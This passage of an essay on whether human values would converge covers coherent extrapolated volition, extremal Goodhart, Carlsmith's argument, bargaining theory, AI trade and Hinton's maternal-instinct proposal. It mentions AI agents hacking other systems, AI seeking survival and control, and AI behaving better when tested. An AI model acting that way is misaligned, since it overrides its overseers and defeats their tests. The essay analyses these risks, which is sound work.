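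The universal misalignment claim is about what people want now, so agreement after reflection would not refute it. But it would mean that many present conflicts rest on mistakes, and that everyone could aim at goals they would eventually accept as their own.

### What humanity would want if it knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed giving a very powerful AI a goal of this kind. Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

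Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. An AI guided by it would predict these wishes and act where they agree.

The part about the people we wished we were covers unwanted feelings as well as missing facts. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, although he believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become less hateful. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the murder, then the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

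Yudkowsky gives names to the difficulties that such predictions face:

- Spread is how uncertain the prediction is.
- Muddle is how far the person's wishes contradict one another, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are now.

This proposal weighs how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would also need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Yudkowsky called the essay obsolete within two days, mainly because he no longer wanted to build these particular rules into the AI from the start, but he thought the rest was close to right.

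He gives several reasons to expect people's extrapolated wishes to agree. Some disagreements come from factual errors or poor reasoning. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, as with the Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hated each other and wanted opposite things. Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other.

Kavka's angels are a problem for this last argument, because they also love everyone and still disagree about whether the last of the water should go to the sick or to the crops. Love would remove the wish to harm the other side, which would help greatly in a place like Belfast, but it would not settle which good people should put first.

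Yudkowsky also relies on the psychology that people share. It includes hundreds of drives, which they rarely notice because everyone they deal with has them too. He thinks a short list of moral rules makes sense only to a creature that already has these drives, so an AI should work from the drives themselves and from how people reason about them.

People can come into conflict because they share a drive, like the parents who each wanted the last school place for their own child. A common psychology helps such parents understand one another, but it would align them only if reflection also made them more impartial.

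Yudkowsky left open whether people's wishes would agree after reflection. He thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a single moral theory for everyone to find. He wanted the AI to fail visibly and safely if humanity turned out to want nothing coherent. He also worried that only 20% of people might care about kindness, even after reflection, and that the other 80% might deny them any say.

People who disagree deeply might still accept the procedure. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building such an AI and fear their own mistakes. He thinks they would advise an atheistic American Jew in their place to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, because they would expect the world to come round to Islam. Yudkowsky would give them the same advice without expecting that result, so one side or the other would be disappointed. Their agreement resembles the deal between the villagers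 Nadia and Owen, who could agree on how to share power only because they expected different weather.

Humanity's extrapolated volition could be something that hardly anybody now wants, which also echoes Rousseau. Yudkowsky saw the danger of letting people use the idea on one another. He wrote that if Fred, the person in his example, has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests.

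### Whether there is anything to find

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny this. Realism might seem to make agreement likely, since everyone would be looking for the same answers.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives reasons to doubt this. They accept that people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs if realism is true. But they think the correct morality would probably seem very strange to most people, and that people might not want to act on it.

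Philosophers disagree about how closely moral belief is tied to motivation. Internalists think that nobody can sincerely believe an act is wrong without having some motive to avoid it. If so, people may prefer not to find out what is right, just as they avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Externalists think that someone can hold such a belief without having any motive to act on it. In that case, everyone might agree that they ought to give more to charity and still keep their money. Agreement about right and wrong is not enough to align people, because alignment depends on what they want, and a thief can accept that theft is wrong and still want to steal.

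Moorhouse and MacAskill focus on subjectivism, a form of anti-realism. It holds that what is right for a person to promote depends on what that person wants, or would want after reflecting in the way they prefer. On this view, the right thing to do is much closer to what people want anyway, but there is no independent truth to lead different people to the same conclusion.

Suppose two people reflect for years and both become classical utilitarians, who think the best outcome is the one with the most pleasure and the least suffering. They still have to agree on which experiences are the most pleasant and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such open choices "free parameters". Methods of reflection also have free parameters. One person may trust a strong intuition over a simple theory, while another does the opposite, and neither is necessarily mistaken.

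These choices rarely matter today. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of pleasure can run a malaria charity together for forty years without discovering the difference. The difference would matter if one of them had enough power to rebuild the world around the most pleasant experience possible.

### Where the train lines part

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the idea that a measure stops being a good guide when people aim at it. For example, managers at Wells Fargo opened phony accounts to earn bonuses. The "extremal" version concerns two things that are correlated among familiar options but not among extreme ones.

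Scott Alexander explains the idea in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm is rarely the one with the strongest grip. Similarly, which countries rank as happiest depends on how happiness is measured. Scandinavian countries come top when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is.

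Everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain. Children learn the word "happy" from clear cases like these, which fit several different ideas of happiness equally well. So two people can have slightly different ideas of happiness and not notice until they consider a less clear case, such as whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica.

Alexander thinks that morality has the same problem in a worse form. He compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, a passenger can take either the Red Line or the Green Line. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map. Religious believers and utilitarians likewise agree that people should give to charity and not steal from the poor. But if each had unlimited power, a utilitarian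 might fill the universe with rats on heroin and a believer might fill it with people singing hymns, and neither would consider the other's universe second best.

A simple example shows why power makes the difference. Suppose Rosa and Glen both want to cure disease, and each gets 10 points for every unit of resources spent on it. Ten units are enough to cure everything. After that, Rosa gets 1 point for each unit spent on pleasure, and Glen gets 1 point for each unit spent on knowledge. Here is what happens to Glen if Rosa makes all the decisions:

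| Units available | Glen's points if Rosa decides | Glen's points if Glen decides | Share he gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 190 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10,090 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,090 | 0.01% |

Rosa and Glen look fully aligned when there are ten units, but when there are a million, Glen gets almost none of what he could have had, even though neither has changed their mind.

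Glen still gets his 100 points, because Rosa has no better use for the first ten units than curing disease. The extremal version of Goodhart's law describes a more frightening possibility. With enough power, Rosa could search through options nobody has considered, and might find a machine that produces more pleasure from those ten units than curing disease would. She would then stop curing disease, and Glen would get nothing.

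Alexander adds that one person can be drawn to several moral systems that conflict in extreme cases. He wants to satisfy all of them at once, so any outcome far from where they agree seems repugnant to him. He thinks this is a problem only for subjectivists like himself, because a realist can do what is actually right even if nobody likes the result.

### Paperclippers to one another

AI researchers sometimes imagine a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It stands for any agent whose goals would leave nothing that people value. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith asks whether the usual reasons for fearing such a machine are also reasons for people to fear one another. The argument has three premises:

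- Value is fragile. A future that lacks just one of the things that matter may be worth almost nothing.
- Extreme optimisation, meaning the pursuit of a goal with enormous power, leads far from one's own goal if the goal pursued is even slightly different.
- Reflection has many stable end points, and different people may reach different ones.

If all three are true, and people's goals still differ even slightly after reflection, then a universe run by almost anybody else would be about as bad for each person as a universe of paperclips.

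Yudkowsky's examples support the premise that value is fragile. If people lost the capacity for boredom, they might spend eternity repeating one perfect experience. If they stopped caring about contact with reality, they might spend eternity plugged into machines that made them believe they were living wonderful lives. Carlsmith points out that some of his own friends would be content with such futures. If they would still be content after reflection, they are in effect paperclippers relative to Yudkowsky.

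The premise about extreme optimisation rests on extremal Goodhart, which applies however small the difference between the goals is. Following a suggestion by the researcher Carl Shulman, Carlsmith imagines classical utilitarians splitting into groups with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. Each group wants to fill the galaxies with its own version and sees little value in the others'. Classical and negative utilitarians differ more than these groups do. They read the same blogs and think in much the same way, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about preventing suffering, would empty it.

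Yudkowsky himself argued, when writing about AI, that reflection has many stable end points. The world corrects an engineer's false beliefs about steel when her bridge falls, but it does not correct people's goals in this way. Someone who removes every inconsistency from their goals can end up with any of many different sets of goals, depending on where they started and how they resolved each conflict. Carlsmith sees no reason why this should apply only to machines, since people's minds are also full of conflicting motives. The woman choosing between three flats had to decide how much rent an extra room was worth, and another woman could reasonably have decided differently.

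Many people's goals are also agent-relative, so two people who agreed completely about what pleasure is could still disagree about which of them should get the galaxies.

Carlsmith extends the argument to changes within one person. Someone's values may shift slightly after they read a book, fall in love or have an upset stomach. A person who accepted all the premises might conclude that they could trust nobody with the future except themselves at that exact moment.

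Carlsmith doesn't believe this. He offers it as a problem for the premises, which he thinks people can question or complicate in many ways. He expects that a great many humans would create a far better future than one full of paperclips, and he suggests that the trouble comes largely from imagining anyone with such unchecked power.

There are good reasons to think the premises are too strong. The researcher Katja Grace compares human values with human faces. A face looks badly wrong without a nose, so one could call faces "fragile" too. But computer programs that learn to draw faces from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. The damage depends on which errors and differences actually occur, and people's values may not differ in the most damaging ways.

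The premises also leave out quantities. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes the claim that each wrong goal becomes dangerous at some amount of optimisation, which may differ between goals, from the claim that a single amount is dangerous for every wrong goal. In the example of Rosa and Glen, Rosa's goal does Glen no harm with ten units and leaves him with almost nothing with a million. If their goals had first diverged after a billion units, a million would have done no harm. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* likewise calls for a formal account of when fragility holds. Without one, nobody can say how much two people must differ before they should fear each other's power.

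The comparison with paperclips also depends on what counts as a bad result. If Rosa controls a million units and keeps curing disease, Glen gets 0.01% of what he could have had, but he lives in a world without disease. The paperclip machine would leave him dead, so calling Rosa a paperclipper ignores the difference between missing out on a paradise and losing one's life.

People may also be easy to satisfy. If Glen wants only 100 units of knowledge, Rosa can give him everything he wants and still have 99.99% of the resources for herself. Many human wishes seem to be like this, since people don't need a galaxy's resources to raise a family or learn the cello. Carlsmith replies that the assumption that people's selfish wishes run out is convenient, and asks whether, if this helps, AI developers could give machines goals that run out too. That possibility seems as much a reason for optimism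 about machines as a problem for the argument about people.

It is uncertain how many wishes can be fully satisfied. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want to collect galaxies as others collect stamps. Some wishes are competitive, since two people cannot both have the grandest monument in the universe. Wealth has not made people very generous so far. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's figures, billionaires own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year after inflation, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings.

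Concern for others may narrow these differences less than one would expect. Suppose Rosa values Glen's points at half of her own. A unit spent on pleasure is then worth 1 point to her and a unit spent on knowledge only half a point, so she still spends everything beyond the cure for disease on pleasure. The same degree of concern closed most of the gap between the two business partners because each extra hour of work was a greater burden than the last. Concern would help here too if extra pleasure eventually became worth less to Rosa.

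In a January 2024 comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett objected that such reasoning proves too much. He agreed with Carlsmith that people should expect poor treatment if those with nearly all the power are indifferent to them. But he suspected that people were relying on a stronger claim, that each new powerful being with different values makes everyone else worse off. If humans don't share their values, that claim would make ordinary population growth bad for each of us. Yet Barnett doubted that anyone would be better off, even in purely selfish terms, on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion, although each person would have a larger share of the power.

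This is a good objection to fearing other people merely because their values differ, since newcomers also bake bread, invent medicines and trade with the people already there. But it does not refute Carlsmith's three premises, which concern what someone would do with control of everything, and a newborn baby is not going to have that control. Barnett adds that a group of newcomers could make things worse if it was warlike or formed a coalition against everyone else.

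### What today's opinions can show

The surveys of values found that people already agree about a good deal, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is weak evidence that they would agree about everything in the end. People with very different ultimate aims all want health, wealth and freedom, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone had plenty of them, people would have to decide what to use them for.

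Pressure to conform also produces agreement. The Mormon Church treated polygamy as a religious duty until the United States government tried to stamp it out. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the global spread of liberal values may likewise be partly due to which countries won wars and which economies grew fastest. If so, further reflection might not move people in the same direction.

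They add that people have not yet reflected much. Two people who set off from the same spot must still be close together after 10 metres, but perhaps not after 100 miles. If their paths are one degree apart, they will be 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

The walk illustrates divergence but is not evidence for it. If some arguments are better than others, reflection may be more like a bowl in which two marbles start on opposite sides and end up together at the bottom. But Moorhouse and MacAskill are surely right that people who start a journey close together may not end it that way.

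Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, reject the hope of agreement more firmly. They call the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would arrive at the same values the "Axiom of Rational Convergence". They find it in much writing on AI alignment, including Yudkowsky's, although he allowed that people's wishes might not cohere.

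Leibo and colleagues compare this axiom to Euclid's assumption about parallel lines. Mathematicians found that they could replace the assumption and still have a consistent geometry, such as the geometry of a sphere. Leibo and colleagues suspect that people can also think consistently about AI safety and ethics without assuming convergence, and they build their own proposals on that basis. The comparison supports treating the axiom as optional but gives no reason to think it false, just as nobody can tell which geometry describes a particular surface without measuring it.

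Their evidence against the axiom is that some disagreements have persisted even as people gained more education, information, time to think and freedom from domination. For example, Christians believe that each person has a soul, and Buddhists deny it. People also disagree about whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, or shares according to effort.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because nobody has ever reflected under ideal conditions, and people who keep disagreeing under ordinary conditions might still agree under ideal ones. Some people still believe that the Earth is a few thousand years old, despite two centuries of geology and a good deal of schooling, but this hardly shows that perfectly rational people would disagree about its age. Leibo and colleagues also cite research on motivated reasoning, in which people argue their way to the conclusion they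 wanted, but ideal reflection is supposed to remove that fault.

They would resist the comparison with geology, because they think standards of evidence are products of a culture. But they accept that better information and discussion could resolve some disagreements, and they consider it an empirical question whether humanity's long conversation leads to the truth.

Persistent disagreement is some evidence that people's values would not converge under ideal reflection. If learning and discussion reliably brought values together, we would expect to see signs of it among people who have had a lot of both. Moral philosophers have spent their careers on these questions, and they still disagree about utilitarianism. How strong this evidence is depends on how far the conditions they work in are from ideal.

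Researchers could learn more by giving people with different values the same information and a long time to think, some in groups and others alone. If only the people in groups came to agree more, the cause might be conformity. That result would still partly support Yudkowsky, because his procedure predicts what people would want if they had grown up together and influenced one another.

### Bargains and threats

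A small minority with the right values might be enough to bring about a very good future if it could trade with everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is more realistic than nearly everyone coming to agree. MacAskill used to put the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After considering arguments like these, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

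People can trade for moral reasons as well as selfish ones. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob about litter, she can agree to stop littering if he starts recycling, and both will think the world has improved. On a much larger scale, people with ordinary moral views might take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to those who want as many happy beings as possible, which would give each side nearly everything it wanted.

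Sometimes the same resources can serve both sides' goals. Rosa and Glen could split their million units and each get about half of what they want. But if they could create people who were both very happy and very wise, and each unit spent on this was worth 0.9 points to both of them, they would each get about 90%.

Such bargains are hardest to find when both sides always want more and each has very particular requirements. Similar values can even make a bargain harder to find, as when Francis I and Charles V both wanted Milan. Two people who want to devote the universe to worship, but of different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

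People who can bargain can also make threats. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, the world may well be worse by his standards than it would be without her. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a few such threats, if carried out, could destroy most of the future's value on moral views that give suffering extra weight. They are not sure that any legal system could reliably prevent this and still be acceptable to everyone.

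Alice can make her threat only because Bob cares about something that she doesn't. If she also cared about animals, even half as much as he does, she would have to harm something she valued to punish him. So Bob could benefit a great deal even if reflection brought their values only a little closer together.

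## How people with different aims live together, and whether AI changes that

People with different aims deal with one another all the time without first agreeing on what the world should be like. Few know, or need to know, what their neighbours would want after years of reflection. A vegetarian can buy bread from a baker who hunts at weekends, and both are better off.

### Trade and repeated dealings

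Even people who want opposite things can often gain from a compromise. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines a struggle between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. Each side has an even chance of winning complete control, so if victory is worth 100 and defeat 0, the struggle is worth 50 to each on average. The welfarists could instead offer to remove only the animals that the ecologists care about least, such as many of the insects, and to keep some of every species. Each side might value this compromise at 60, and would then be better off with a guaranteed 60 than with the struggle.

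The compromise works because the ecologists care more about some animals than others. It would not appeal to someone who values each extra unit more than the last. Tomasik's example is an agent who thinks a happy brain twice as large is four times as valuable. Half of all matter would give this agent only a quarter of what it could get from the whole, so it would rather toss a coin for everything. People can also refuse to trade what they hold sacred. Offering them money for it tends to make them less willing to compromise, although they may give way in return for something else they hold sacred.

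Trade also requires some trust, because a buyer who gets the goods first can gain by not paying. Repeated dealings give both sides a reason to be honest. Suppose a grocer and a farmer each gain 3 a month if both keep their word. One who cheats gains 5 that month, but the other stops trusting them, and each gains only 1 a month from then on. If there is always a chance *q* that they will still be trading the next month, honesty is worth 3/(1 − *q*) on average and cheating is worth 5 + *q*/(1 − *q*). Honesty is at least as profitable if *q* is at least one half. The grocer should therefore be careful with a selfish farmer who is about to emigrate, even if he has been honest so far.

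The political scientist Robert Axelrod held computer tournaments of repeated games like this one. According to Tomasik, the programs that did well tended never to cheat first and responded in kind to both cheating and cooperation.

This kind of retaliation is useless if one side can get rid of the other. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who both prefer peace to a gunfight. However long they expect to share a town, the threat of retaliation can't keep the peace between them, because a dead man can't retaliate, so they need a sheriff to enforce it.

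### Peas, boxes and a vase

Courts enforce most commercial agreements. They also decide what an agreement requires when the parties forgot to cover something. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that people always forget something. For example, a farmer might agree to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, without either side mentioning what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

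A complete contract would set out what each party must do in every possible situation. People can't write one, because they can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court may be unable to check some facts. Sometimes they leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to the problem of specifying what an AI system should do. A robot rewarded for every box it carries across a room will knock over a vase in its path, because the vase doesn't affect its reward. A human worker on the same terms would walk round the vase, although there is nothing about vases in her contract. She knows that if she broke it, her employer might charge her for it, fire her or tell other employers, and she might also feel ashamed. So even a worker who wants only her wages will act much as if she shared her employer's wish to keep the vase.

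The worker should probably sacrifice the vase if the boxes contain urgent supplies for injured patients. But if the patients think the vase is sacred and that breaking it would anger the gods, perhaps she shouldn't. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that developers can't write all of a community's norms into a machine, just as they couldn't put them all into a contract. They conjecture that AI systems will have to consult norms outside their instructions, as the worker does.

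*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can learn norms in this way. A newcomer joined two other agents to discuss hard exam questions. Those two followed an arbitrary rule that the newcomer hadn't been told, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because", and refused to share their reasoning if the newcomer broke it. Newcomers that could only look back at earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rule. Newcomers with an extra component for working out norms did better, but they also copied the others' irrelevant habits, even when the researchers penalised them for it. The newcomer was a small model, so today's best models may do better, although some of the extra components used much stronger models.

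An agent that has worked out the norm also needs a reason to follow it. The worker with the boxes has one because other people can punish her for breaking it.

### Dividing a hundred units

When nobody can enforce an agreement, the terms depend partly on what each side could get by fighting. Fearon asked why states ever go to war when both sides could avoid the losses from fighting by agreeing on the likely result beforehand.

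Suppose A and B dispute 100 units, the winner of a fight takes them all, and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. At even odds, each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from a fight, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 40. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and A and B lose *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> by fighting, as fractions of the disputed total, both prefer a peaceful split when A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

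| A's chance of winning | Cost to A | Cost to B | A expects from a fight | B expects from a fight | B's share in a peaceful split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 0 to 20 |
| 99% | 10 | 10 | 89 | −9 | 0 to 11 |
| 99% | 0 | 10 | 99 | −9 | 0 to 1 |

In every row, some peaceful split leaves both sides better off than fighting would, because fighting always wastes something. Baliga and Sjostrom similarly argue that a lopsided balance of power cannot by itself explain war, since the expected loser could hand over resources without a fight. But the peaceful split may be very bad for the weaker side. If A loses nothing by fighting, B can get at most one unit, unless A cares what happens to B.

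Fearon assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over, that neither enjoys gambling, and that both know there is some true chance of each winning. These assumptions seem mild, yet wars still happen, and he gives two main explanations for this.

One reason states go to war is that each side knows things the other doesn't and has reasons to mislead. Before their war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies. But Russia would not have believed Japan if it had boasted of its strength, and Japan could not have explained its plan of attack without ruining the plan.

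The other explanation is that a side growing stronger cannot make a binding promise to be generous later. Suppose A and B will have 100 units to divide in each of the next three years, and a war would settle the division for all the remaining years. A has an even chance of winning now and a 99% chance from next year on.

- If B attacks now, it expects half of 300 units minus the cost of 10, which is 140.
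- If B waits, the most A can give it this year is 100. Next year A could expect 188 of the remaining 200 units from a war, so B could get no more than 12 of them. Waiting is worth at most 112.

B therefore attacks, although both sides would do better with an even split every year, which would give each 150. B fears the peace terms it would have to accept, not a later attack by A. Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to break down in this way in several kinds of dispute.

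Fearon notes that the stronger side can sometimes prevent such a war by giving up part of its new strength. The weaker side also has reason not to hand over anything that would weaken it further. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought Stalin would use the islands to demand more, and the two countries went to war.

### Hiring a machine that wants paperclips

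In *Clarifying two uses of "alignment"*, Barnett (2024) argues that AI systems could be safe without sharing people's values. An AI might do what someone wants because it wants the same thing, or because it gets something in return. A machine that cared only about paperclips could take a job, do it well and spend its wages on paperclips.

Barnett imagines a future in which AI systems own property and sell their work, while people live comfortably on their investments and on payments from the state. He gives several reasons why the machines would leave people's property alone. They would inherit human customs and rely on the law for their own plans. They would also become obsolete as newer models arrived, so they would not want a rule that let stronger systems take property from obsolete ones. A very able AI could get rich instead of trying to seize power, since the attempt might fail and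 each ally the plotters recruited would make them more likely to get caught.

The law professor Peter Salib also wants to keep the peace through trade. In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), he says that under current law, the peaceful outcome for people and AI systems with different goals would be "ignoring each other". The AI systems might, for example, go off and use Jupiter's resources. Salib would give them the right to make contracts, own property and sue, so that they and humans could make many small, profitable trades over time. Both sides would lose those gains if they fought.

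Barnett compares people in his imagined future to the old. The comparison is good because pensioners do no paid work and could not defend their homes against a group of young attackers, yet most keep their savings until they die. But the young have reasons not to rob them, since the young have parents, expect to be old themselves, and would have to deal with the police.

Critics of Barnett's position reply that people who can't rely on anyone's goodwill have two protections, their usefulness and their ability to make trouble. Advanced AI could remove both. Economists have long pointed out that people can trade profitably even with someone who is better than they are at everything, because that person's time is limited. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still needs a secretary. But this doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a company can run an AI that does a clerk's whole job for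 a pound a day, it will have little reason to pay a clerk more than that.

People might still live well on what they own, so legal protection of property matters more. A woman whose field would be an ideal site for a data centre is rich only if a court will enforce her ownership. Otherwise, a developer could take the field without paying her.

Barnett is right that trade usually wastes less than war, but people could still fare badly under peace. The last row of the table describes a side so strong that it would lose nothing by fighting. That side could keep the peace and still leave everyone else with one unit out of a hundred. Its rules might protect obsolete machines, which could still cause trouble, but not people.

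Like a growing power, AI systems that expected to become much stronger could not bind themselves to honour today's bargains once they were stronger, and people who expected this might try to shut them down while they still could. One remedy would be for people to keep control of something the systems needed, such as the power stations, but they would have to keep that control for as long as they wanted the bargain to last.

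Developers could try to make AI systems want to obey the law. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (2026) argues that lawyers have worked for centuries on problems much like AI alignment, and that machines could learn the solutions from statutes and court judgments. On this view, law should be a "coach" for AI as well as an umpire. A reader of *A case for AI safety via law* objected that somebody would still have to instil respect for the law. If AI systems came to do most of the work of police officers, soldiers and judges, people's legal protection would depend on those systems wanting to apply the law.

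AI agents already appear to break the rules people give them at times. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in the summer of 2026 that agents had hacked into other systems. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel told Egan that the agents were amoral rather than evil, and were only trying to complete their goals. This casts some doubt on Barnett's view, which depends on selfish agents finding it worthwhile to obey the law.

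### Not having to find out

Because no one has unlimited power, people rarely have to worry about what others would do with it. A patient may have no idea what his dentist would do with such power, and he is safe with her partly because she will never have it. Carlsmith writes that the way people live together now involves "a heavy dose of not having to find out". Constitutions deliberately divide power, and most people could not gain much of it without help from others who would object.

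Slightly different ideas of happiness are harmless between two neighbours who can each veto the other's plans for their street, though the same differences seem dangerous in people with unlimited power. If the same holds for AI, much of what writers call the problem of AI's values would be a problem about the balance of power.

Carlsmith doesn't find this very comforting, because AI might upset that balance. He also warns that having many competing AI systems instead of one wouldn't necessarily keep people safe. Machines whose goal is to make staples and machines whose goal is to make thumbtacks might reach a stable balance of power in a world with no people. He thinks good values need enough power behind them to be protected, though not necessarily enough to rule the world.

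An AI system could share few of people's goals and still live peacefully with them, as long as it refused to kill or rob anyone even when it could get away with it. But that refusal would itself be a value, and people would depend on it more as their own power declined.

### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel prize in physics for his work on neural networks, wants to give AI systems values that would protect people who have no power. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving them "maternal instincts". In his view, there is just one known case where the less intelligent side controls the smarter one: "a mother being controlled by her baby". Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton expects any capable AI agent to try to stay alive and gain more control, whatever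 its other goals. He thinks people should stop hoping to dominate such systems.

Hinton told Zhao (2025) that evolution put enormous effort into this arrangement and that a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying. At a 2026 conference in Toronto, he said that AI systems should care more about people than about themselves, and that only such systems could protect people from rogue ones (BetaKit, *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*). He called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far".

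The division of the 100 units depends heavily on how much the machine cares about B. Suppose A is all-powerful and values each unit that goes to B at half as much as one of its own. If extra units never become worth less to A, it will keep everything, just as Rosa spent nothing on knowledge for Glen. If A values B's units even slightly more than its own, as Hinton wants, it will give everything away. Between these extremes, the result depends on how quickly extra units lose value to A. If both sides' well-being grows with the logarithm of what they have, a weight of one half gives B a third of the total. A weight of one hundredth gives B about 1 unit out of 100, but about 9,900 out of a million, so in a rich enough world B could receive a lot even if A cares about it only a little.

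*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which tries to build such care into neural networks, treats it as a boundary instead of a weight. The machine may pursue its own goals, but no gain in them should ever make crossing the boundary worthwhile. If care were a fixed weight, a large enough gain could outweigh it. The developers would have to draw the boundary in the right place.

A powerful AI might be able to rewrite its own code. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Hinton argued that a caring AI would choose not to remove its care. A mother may long to sleep when her baby cries, but she would not want to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. The argument is persuasive, but it applies to any goal. A machine that wanted paperclips would also want to keep wanting them, and one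 whose care for people was slightly wrong might keep the mistake.

Entrepreneur reported that Hinton did not know how to create such care technically, and a year later IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) noted that researchers still had no reliable method. *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) reports a stronger objection from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that a machine could at best simulate maternal care because computers lack the chemistry, physiology and brain mechanisms it depends on. Boran adds that simulated care does not guarantee how the machine will behave when its incentives change.

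Thagard gives a good reason not to expect the human mechanism in a computer, but something else might have the same effect. People would be safe with a machine that reliably protected them, whether or not it felt anything, but it would be harder to know that it was reliable. Hinton worries that AI systems may notice when someone is testing them and behave better, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

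Boran also calls the metaphor sexist because it treats self-sacrifice as natural for women. Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, questions whether there is a single maternal instinct, since the bond with a baby varies between mothers and is often learned. If there isn't one, "maternal instinct" is a poor specification for an engineer to work from. But fathers and adoptive parents also make great sacrifices for children, so Hinton's argument could work without the instinct as long as the care is real.

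Parental care shows that a strong and intelligent being can devote itself to someone who has nothing to offer in return, but whether machines would do the same is much less clear. Evolution favoured the care of babies because babies carry their parents' genes, and an AI has no such stake in people. Parental care is also conditional in many species, as with the earwigs that ate their own eggs. When human parents neglect or abuse their children, relatives, neighbours and courts can step in, but they couldn't if the parent were more powerful than everyone else put together.

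The baby's control is also narrower than Hinton's phrase suggests. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it cannot choose where the family lives or stop her taking it to the doctor. Fei-Fei Li, another leading computer scientist, disagreed with the proposal and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Her objection seems right about adults, who usually want to make their own decisions even when someone wiser could make them. Most parents also expect their children to grow up and run their own lives, whereas people might always be less capable than the machines.

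Parents care most about their own children. A mother who would die for her son may also push him ahead of other children in the queue for a school place. Similarly, an AI that felt like a mother towards one company's customers or one country's citizens could be dangerous to everyone else. An AI that cared equally about all eight billion people would be less like a mother, and it would still have to decide what to do when people wanted different things.

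## What AI could be aligned to if people are not aligned

Researchers have proposed several alignment targets for AI systems that serve people with different aims. Some require people to agree only on something smaller than all their goals, such as a list of forbidden outcomes or a way of settling disputes. The others let one party decide.

### The owner and everyone else

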